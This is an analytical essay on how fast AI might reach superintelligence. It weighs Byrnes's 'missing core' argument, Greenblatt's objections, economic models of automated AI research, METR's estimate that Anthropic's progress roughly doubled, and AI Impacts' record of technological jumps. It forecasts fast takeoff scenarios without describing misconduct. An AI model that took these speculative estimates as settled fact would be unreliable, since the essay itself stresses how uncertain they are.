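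The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction fits self-improving AI better than a missing component. A chain reaction is a feedback loop because each neutron helps to make the next ones, but adding a missing component need not involve feedback.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and physicist by training who studies the brain's algorithms, gave an example without feedback. In the discussion of his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026; LLMs are large language models and RL is reinforcement learning), he compared two models on a problem that requires twenty correct steps in a row. One model gets each step right 10% of the time and the other 95% of the time. The table adds some values in between and treats the steps as independent.

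| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all twenty right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who tested only the whole problem would see almost no progress until the model got about 80% of steps right, and then a great deal. Byrnes concluded that raising a model's accuracy per step from 10% to 95% can let it solve problems it never solved before without giving it a new way of solving them. Someone who tested problems of five or ten steps would see the improvement coming, so thresholds are most surprising when nobody is measuring the component that matters.

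#### Why a large payoff may not mean a sudden one

AI Impacts has an economic objection to sudden gains of this kind. Suppose a gun that shoots bullets at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one that falls just short. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second will then pay heavily to reach 500. They may get there in one jump, but the new gun will also cost far more, so value for money will improve much less suddenly than speed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. Their explosive power per unit of mass jumped, but it isn't obvious that their cost-effectiveness did. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

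The argument works only if people can see the threshold in advance. Gun makers know the speed they need, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers don't know which improvement will be the important one. If they're right, nobody would spend extra money to reach it early, and the gain could come cheaply and all at once.

#### Systems with one weak skill

The unevenness of machine abilities also supports the missing-piece view. To replace a person at a job, a system must be at least adequate at every part of it. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its other skills may be far above human level. For example, AI Impacts suggests that self-driving cars may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. When the cars become common, bicycle safety could improve suddenly.

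AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also supply whatever the machine lacks. Drivers benefited from computer navigation long before computers could drive. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver can't make use of a computer's speed. Similarly, if a language model needs a person to keep a long project on track, the model may write a report in a minute, but the project still moves at the person's pace. Once the model no longer needs that person, the work could speed up a great deal, even if the model's other skills had been improving steadily for years.

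### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

Byrnes himself holds a more specific and extreme version of the view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core" and that language models don't have it. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) He thinks AI companies are working around its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering, and that no amount will be enough.

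His example of what is missing is the ability to build a business. He expects that no language model will ever write a plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People do this without a more intelligent being assigning them tasks, so some algorithm must be able to do it.

Byrnes offers the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, which starts in a random state and learns to see, talk, reason and control the body. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of how this algorithm works, but nobody has turned one into a program with anything like the cortex's abilities.

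He has a second argument for readers who doubt this picture of the cortex. The design of the whole brain has to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet with that one design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the African savannah.

This shows that a general learning algorithm is possible and can be described fairly briefly, but not that it is easy to find. It also leaves open whether half of the algorithm would be useless or about half as good as the whole, and the speed of takeoff depends heavily on that.

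Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do research to adapt AI to a new field such as industrial design, because the system will learn the field as a person does. Most economists expect people to do that research, while many AI researchers expect AI to do it. Byrnes's view fits how people learn to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot: they can get much better within hours, without a new kind of brain. He therefore argues directly for the strong conclusion, superintelligence in nearly all domains, without relying on chess engines or other narrow systems.

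### How little computation and research he expects

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed and train it from scratch. He expects this to take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

Byrnes's figures are roughly consistent. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that GPT-4's training took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a thousandth of that is $2 \times 10^{22}$. A single card might need many months or longer, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At about $10^{15}$ operations a second each, ten of them would finish in 23 days, compared with his estimate of "maybe a couple weeks". This only checks his arithmetic, and the thousandfold saving remains a guess.

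He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will be perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Thirty person-years is fifteen researchers working for two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the gap to last at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run closing it.

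He is much less definite about when this period will begin. He usually says 5 to 25 years, and adds that nobody really knows.

#### Why most of the work would come first

Byrnes's reasoning depends on a contrast between brain-like systems and language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text. Imitation quickly gives language models impressive abilities, but he thinks it makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. He compares a brain-like system, which would have to learn from scratch, to AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but a little more training then makes it far better than any human.

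Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children developed without growing up around a grammatical language. A language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. He concludes that human learning is very different from imitation, and that whatever could stop a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing anything impressive.

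Developers could then improve a human-level system in many ways. They could add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learned. A sceptic could answer that developers would use these methods earlier, to make up for weaknesses in the algorithm. Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any single method but thinks it can't be true of all of them. He argues that slow progress requires an obstacle that lets a system become impressive and then holds it back for years, and he can't see what that would be. If developers did get stuck, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much easier to use once someone understood the brain's learning algorithm in outline.

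None of this requires AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because recalcitrance will be low, while the usual self-improvement argument relies on a huge increase in effort. AI that did AI research could shorten the takeoff further, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would already be highly capable in every other domain by the time it could do that research well.

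### Objections to a single core

AI Impacts considered an earlier form of this argument, called "one algorithm". If intelligence is simple, people might discover it in a few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step could bring huge progress. If we don't have the right algorithm yet, finding it could cause a jump. But if deep learning is already that algorithm, what remains is mostly gathering enough hardware, which we should expect to go more smoothly.

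AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. Anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than other inventions and that simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely arrive late and suddenly, but he lists some that did, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These are weak comparisons with AI, because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year to find them. Causal inference is a better one. By his account, researchers were confused about it for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. It shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution, but since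 nobody has a proof, we can't say whether it is simple.

#### Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff

The most detailed criticism came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in a comment under Byrnes's post. He argued that developers will have a weak version of any new kind of AI before a complete one, and will probably combine it with language models, so its benefits will arrive more gradually. He also argued that they will use far more hardware than the finished algorithm needs. He expects someone to use a large computing cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and he expects this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

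Greenblatt also argued that a simple core can still take a lot of work to develop. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, but getting from that core to the current systems took many years of research. He suggested that inefficiency could be the obstacle Byrnes couldn't see. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and removing that waste would take time.

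He turned the AlphaZero comparison into numbers. He placed a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program at about 7.5. From AlphaZero's results, he estimated that ten times more computation adds 2 to 4 standard deviations. Covering the distance would then take roughly 30 to 300 times more computation, which an AI company could supply fairly quickly if it had started small. But he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in practice, once AI matches the best humans. If that rate applied to the whole 5.5 standard deviations, the increase would be

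$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

No company already using a large cluster could buy that much extra hardware in a year or two, so most of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) addresses this question.

Byrnes replied mostly to the point about combining methods. He asked readers to imagine a device in someone's brain that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation, which he thought would get in the way of her understanding. In his view, it is useful to be able to predict what other people would say, but not to be forced to say it. He then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors.

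Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison doesn't fit a breakthrough in a basement. It suggests that language models will first automate a substantial share of human work, and that a new method using vast amounts of computation will then overtake the best humans over a year or two. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, but this flaw is large because the amount of computation is one of the main things they disagree about.

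Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations, because evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful. If there are twenty, developers might have a weak general system after finding a few and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that the intermediate versions would not do anything that language models couldn't already do, so nobody would find them impressive until the work was almost complete. A third participant added that people who copy a machine may not follow the order in which its inventors built it. The modern steam engine developed from cruder engines that worked, but someone who takes one apart and copies the pieces may get nothing to run until the last piece is in place.

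The steam-engine point explains how a gradual history could still lead to a sudden result, but it doesn't make that result likely, because engineers can build a crude engine first and usually prefer to. Byrnes's argument depends on the useful versions coming only at the end, and his best evidence is a program for board games, where self-play provides unlimited practice with a perfect simulator. He seems far too confident in his range of 0 to 30 person-years, given that nobody has discovered the system's algorithm.

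#### How new the new method would have to be

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree that runs from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning around 2010 to the transformer, the architecture of current language models, in 2017. He then asks where a future general AI would branch off. He thinks it would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well.

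A late branch would support the missing-piece view in one way, because developers could reuse their existing chips, software and experience and would have less left to invent. It would also make Greenblatt's hybrids easier to build. Byrnes expects an earlier branch, with a learning algorithm very different from those now in use.

### Language models in late 2026

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever developers added to them, and that "we'll find out one way or the other quite soon". The question was still open in late 2026, when language models had become much more capable but had not reached superintelligence. Byrnes kept his position in the discussion of his 2026 post, repeating that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He presented this as an opinion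 and did not defend it there.

The post makes the narrower claim that language models still get most of their power from imitation. Reinforcement learning had by then become a substantial part of training, at a rough guess 20% of the computation. But an hour of it gives a model far less information than an hour of pretraining, because the model must finish a long attempt before it learns whether it succeeded, while in pretraining it learns something from every word. Byrnes concludes that reinforcement learning changes the model only slightly, though in a way that companies value highly.

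One reader objected that some information matters much more than the rest. Knowing which pastry a certain bakery sells has almost no effect on how a model reasons, while a few improvements to its general reasoning methods could change everything it does. Byrnes mostly agreed, though he thinks pretraining also shapes a model's reasoning and goals. The objection is especially relevant to the missing-piece view because, if a small component can transform a system, the change that reinforcement learning makes may be important even though it is small.

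New mathematical results from language models, including one on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, also challenge the missing-piece view. Byrnes thinks these results add to mathematics in small steps. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the unit distance result using concepts they already had. He contrasts this with the growth of number theory over two centuries, and with AlphaZero, which built its own understanding of Go from nothing.

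This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test. He admits that he finds it tricky to predict from the supposed limitation what future models will or won't do. He is confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but almost any lesser achievement would be consistent with his claim. The company example from 2025 is a better test, because a language model that built such a company alone would refute him. Each year without one would support him only slightly.

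#### Continual learning as the missing piece

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagree about whether continual learning is what language models lack. Some agree with Byrnes that a system has to learn this way from the beginning, so no later training can turn an imitator into a continual learner. Others think companies could already build a version but have little reason to, since they replace their models every few months and each customer's copy would then have to start learning again.

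One commenter says that if a person needs to see a task 5 to 10 times, a system that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and nobody would want to train it. A component could therefore improve gradually and still seem to arrive suddenly. Going from a hundred times slower than people to twenty times slower would change little in practice, because 100 to 200 demonstrations are still too many, but getting down to twice as slow could change a great deal. Developers who measured learning speed would see the gradual improvement, though their customers might not.

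### Unused hardware and copies

The chips that train a large model can then run a great many copies of it, so the first human-level system could become a large workforce almost at once. AI Impacts describes a stronger form of this argument. Searching for a good design probably takes more computation than training one system, and training takes more than running it. By the time the search succeeds, there should be plenty of hardware to train and run the system.

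A worked example shows the scale. Suppose a company trains a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations over 100 days. This is a hypothetical run, 25 times the size of Byrnes's figure for GPT-4. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{19}$$

operations per second. Now assume that one copy of the finished system needs $10^{15}$ operations a second. That is about what one H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can perform according to *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. The company could then run

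$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{19}}{10^{15}} \approx 58{,}000$$

copies at once. The assumption of one chip per copy determines the answer. If each copy needed a hundred chips, there would be 580, and if ten copies could share a chip, there would be 580,000.

The number of copies may depend as much on memory as on raw speed. An H200 can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second but can read only 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so to run at full speed it has to perform about 200 operations for every byte it reads. Operators manage this by processing many streams of text together, so that each time the chip reads part of the model, it uses that part for all of them. But each stream also needs its own working memory, perhaps 10 gigabytes, and a thousand streams would take 10 terabytes.

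Byrnes's hardware argument is much more extreme. He thinks that if one gaming card is enough for a human-level system, the world may already contain enough chips for hundreds of millions of such systems. A successful system could then spread far beyond the company that built it without waiting for a new data centre.

AI Impacts mainly replies that the first unit of almost every product takes a great deal of effort and later ones take far less, which is especially clear with software. Someone who writes a better audio player can copy it to millions of computers, but most of those computers already have a slightly worse player, so the world's ability to play music hardly changes. In the same way, the 58,000 copies would replace an earlier AI model already running on the same chips. If the earlier model did the work nearly as well, the company would gain only the difference between them.

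AI Impacts accepts that human-level software would have spread quickly and made a huge difference if it had appeared at the time of the review, since computers were doing nothing comparable. But software that far ahead of its predecessors would already have been a discontinuity, which copying can enlarge but can't cause.

This reply is convincing for systems that improve by small steps, but the missing-piece view still holds in one important case. Suppose last year's model could do every part of a research project except keep track of it for more than a day, and this year's model can do that too. Copies of the old model needed human supervision, so a company with 500 supervisors could get useful work from only a few thousand copies, however many chips it owned. With the new model it could use all 58,000. The new model would be only slightly better on most tests, but the company would get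 many times more research out of the same hardware.

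## The feedback view: AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress

In the example of the 58,000 copies, a company used its chips for research. If the research is about AI, it produces a better system, which can do the next round of research faster. On the feedback view, this loop would make takeoff fast. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, the AI in this loop needs to surpass humans only at AI research. The faster research could then produce systems for medicine, law or engineering.

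AI research also suits machines better than most professional work. Much of it consists of writing code, running experiments and checking a number, such as a model's prediction error or the cost of training it, so a system gets quick, clear feedback. Choosing what to study is harder to learn, because a researcher may wait months to find out whether the choice was good.

The feedback loop can start before AI replaces any researchers, because a system that helps them work slightly faster also lets them build its successor a little sooner. How much progress speeds up depends on how strong this effect is and whether it grows or fades as the easy improvements run out.

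### A model of the loop

Economists describe the loop with a theory of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation a developer needs to reach a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time a model needs to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700. By that measure, $A$ rose 700-fold, doubling about every nine months.

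If $L$ is the amount of research labour, the theory gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $g = L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$.

The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to research labour. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the progress. It is usually lower for human researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find. If $\beta$ is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of $A$ takes twice as long as the last. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors show this slowdown, and they have kept growing only by adding more researchers.

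AI changes this because it can supply the labour. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. If these do all the work, $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress therefore accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes three months. At $\lambda = 1.2$ each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and at $\lambda = 0.8$ it takes 15% longer. (A value above 1 would be odd for people, but better software also makes each AI researcher more able, and in this simple version $\lambda$ has to cover that gain too.)

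| Doublings | Total improvement | Months at λ = 1.2 | Months at λ = 1 | Months at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 17 | 30 | 61 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 22 | 60 | 303 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After six months, software has improved about 4.5-fold, 4-fold or 3.7-fold, but after a year it has improved about 38-fold, 16-fold or 10-fold.

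The exponents don't stay constant. If they did, the doubling times at $\lambda = 1.2$ would add up to a finite number, $3/(1-0.87)$, or about 23 months, and software would be infinitely good by then. The twentieth doubling would have to take less than a week, while training a large model takes months. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast by using the rest. And AI may help with some parts of the work and not with others. If two processes each use half of the computation and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, overall efficiency rises only 1.98-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, an acceleration that stops when the part AI doesn't improve takes up most of the computation.

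These limits rule out infinite improvement but still allow a very large change. In the fast case, software improves a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, in 17 months, so a ceiling at that point would come too late to prevent a fast takeoff.

People often call the loop *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about what the term means. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. They instead use *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of chips, stay fixed.

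### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ from history. If $A$ has grown at a steady rate $g_A$ while research effort grew at a steady rate $g_L$, the two effects must have cancelled out, so $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$ and

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the ratio is exactly 1.

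*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, is the best-known attempt to apply such evidence to automated research. Eth and Davidson concluded that once AI could do all of AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means a ratio above 1. The conclusion is uncertain because they relied heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, and because the historical record covers mostly human researchers. A million copies of one model may duplicate one another's work much more than a million people would, because they are likely to produce the same ideas.

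*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the model, parallelization constraints would appear as a low $\lambda$.

### Experiments need computation as well as labour

The simple model also leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas, which many critics consider its worst weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers keeps doubling while the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers will increasingly have to wait for one another's experiments to finish.

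*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of a project by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose researchers spend 60% of a project's time thinking and coding and 40% waiting for results. Making the thinking and coding ten times faster would make the project 2.2 times faster, and making them instantaneous would make it only 2.5 times faster.

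Real researchers would adapt, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run, so a less rigid version of the model lets labour partly replace computation. If labour has a weight of 0.6 and experiments 0.4, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by $2^{0.6}$, a 52% increase. With a fixed number of experiments, the $\lambda$ of 1.2 in the worked example then falls to 0.72, and progress slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking 21% longer than the last.

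Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If doubling $A$ halves that computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the value returns to 1.2. They add that more efficient algorithms can also shorten the time it takes to train a model from scratch, which is now months.

So the disagreement is about whether small, cheap experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues report 2025 estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for pretraining had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. This favours the critics, because if many improvements show their full value only in large models, researchers have to test them there, and those tests won't get much cheaper as long as the largest models keep growing.

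Direct evidence is scarce. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental computation to try to estimate how well each can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of each and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

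### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed figures on AI's share of the work. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads," which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large pieces under close direction, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

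Anthropic reported these figures itself, compiling them from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also acknowledged, in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that it used its own models to make the ratings. Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only who does the work, and AI could lead a quarter of the work without making it much faster overall.

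OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI grew from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't show what researchers accomplished with that spending.

Output figures can mislead too. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that research needn't have sped up nearly as much. Faster coding lets a team try more ideas, but many of the extra ideas will be bad. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts.

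### How much faster the research goes

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed key staff. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

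Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considers that share very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

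Staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing. Still, the two figures are consistent, because by Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall pace.

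The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in test scores to a one-off jump from the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos, which leaves a lower speed-up of about 1.4, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR says evidence it saw in private made it take the higher figure more seriously, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

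METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The evidence as a whole makes a real speed-up likely, but the public part alone gives little reason to favor an estimate of 2x over 1.5x.

Within weeks, Anthropic changed its position on whether AI-assisted research had doubled the pace of progress, which is a threshold in its safety policy. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling due to AI. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met the next day, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

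### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, or that the acceleration will continue. Research could double in speed once and then stay at the new rate. Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying three quantities:

- The return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
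- The effect of efficiency on ability, about 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The effect of ability on research, meaning the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point.

For the loop to sustain itself, the product has to exceed 1, so each point must raise research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents launched. That makes the product about 0.59, and they judge that the loop is getting stronger but is still too weak to sustain itself.

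Even below the threshold, the loop more than doubles the eventual effect of new researchers and chips. A 1% efficiency gain leads, through better AI, to a further 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Progress would still slow if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing.

This conclusion is uncertain because it depends on growth rates that nobody knows well. The threefold figure for efficiency covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates for the whole training process, including one of tenfold a year. Using that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. On the other hand, research effort may be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of research computation used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.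 If effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The 9% estimate is also uncertain because it comes largely from self-reports.

METR's later assessment found no bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would clearly stop progress within 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in this conclusion.

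### Faster at what?

The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, so these could accelerate while others lag. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* acceleration. They think it could plausibly cover tasks with easily checked answers, including much of coding and mathematics, and reach other work later or not at all. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate consist of tasks with easily checked answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in tests requiring research judgment, AI models designed evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful.

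*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that the systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable records, so his finding and METR's could both be correct.

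## The gradual view: many components, near-equal predecessors and slow uses

Defenders of the gradual view expect gaps between test results and real work, like the one Naam found, almost everywhere. Their three arguments are about near-equal predecessors, separate skills and slow adoption. Different people make these arguments, which partly conflict, but they all treat AI as a technology like any other, so it matters how often other technologies leap ahead.

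### How often technologies jump

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group completed in 2020. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump. For those they pursued, they chose something measurable, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and gathered historical records of it. They then extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and worked out how many years early each new record came. If a measure stood at $y_0$, had been rising by $r$ a year, and reached $y_1$ after $t$ years, the size of the discontinuity in years is

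$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - t$$

In AI Impacts' example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years *large*. It called a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record departed from it. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 events, in 20 of the 38 trends. Most of these jumps departed from trends too noisy or sparse to be sure about, and only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

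Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice its power (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Another of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. It cut the time to send a short message from over a week by ship to hours, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

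The size of a jump can depend heavily on how one extends the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing faster than exponentially. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that steeper curve.

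#### What the count implies for AI

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, lists "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, the survey assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

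Katja Grace, one of the main researchers on the AI Impacts project, concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This weakens several of the group's earlier replies to arguments for sudden progress in AI. Those replies relied on jumps of more than ten years' progress being extremely rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five when it wrote them.

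How rare jumps are also depends on whether they are measured against time or progress. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, so one is very unlikely in any given decade. But these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The rate per year is the right figure for estimating whether a jump will happen next year, but the share of progress is better for estimating whether AI will pass the human level in a jump, because AI has to cover that stretch of progress at some point, however long it takes. This gives a starting estimate of one in seven or less, which favours the gradual view but leaves a real chance that it is wrong.

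Jumps also tend to come with faster progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. Around the time of a large jump in 1987, the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this link a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress soon afterwards.

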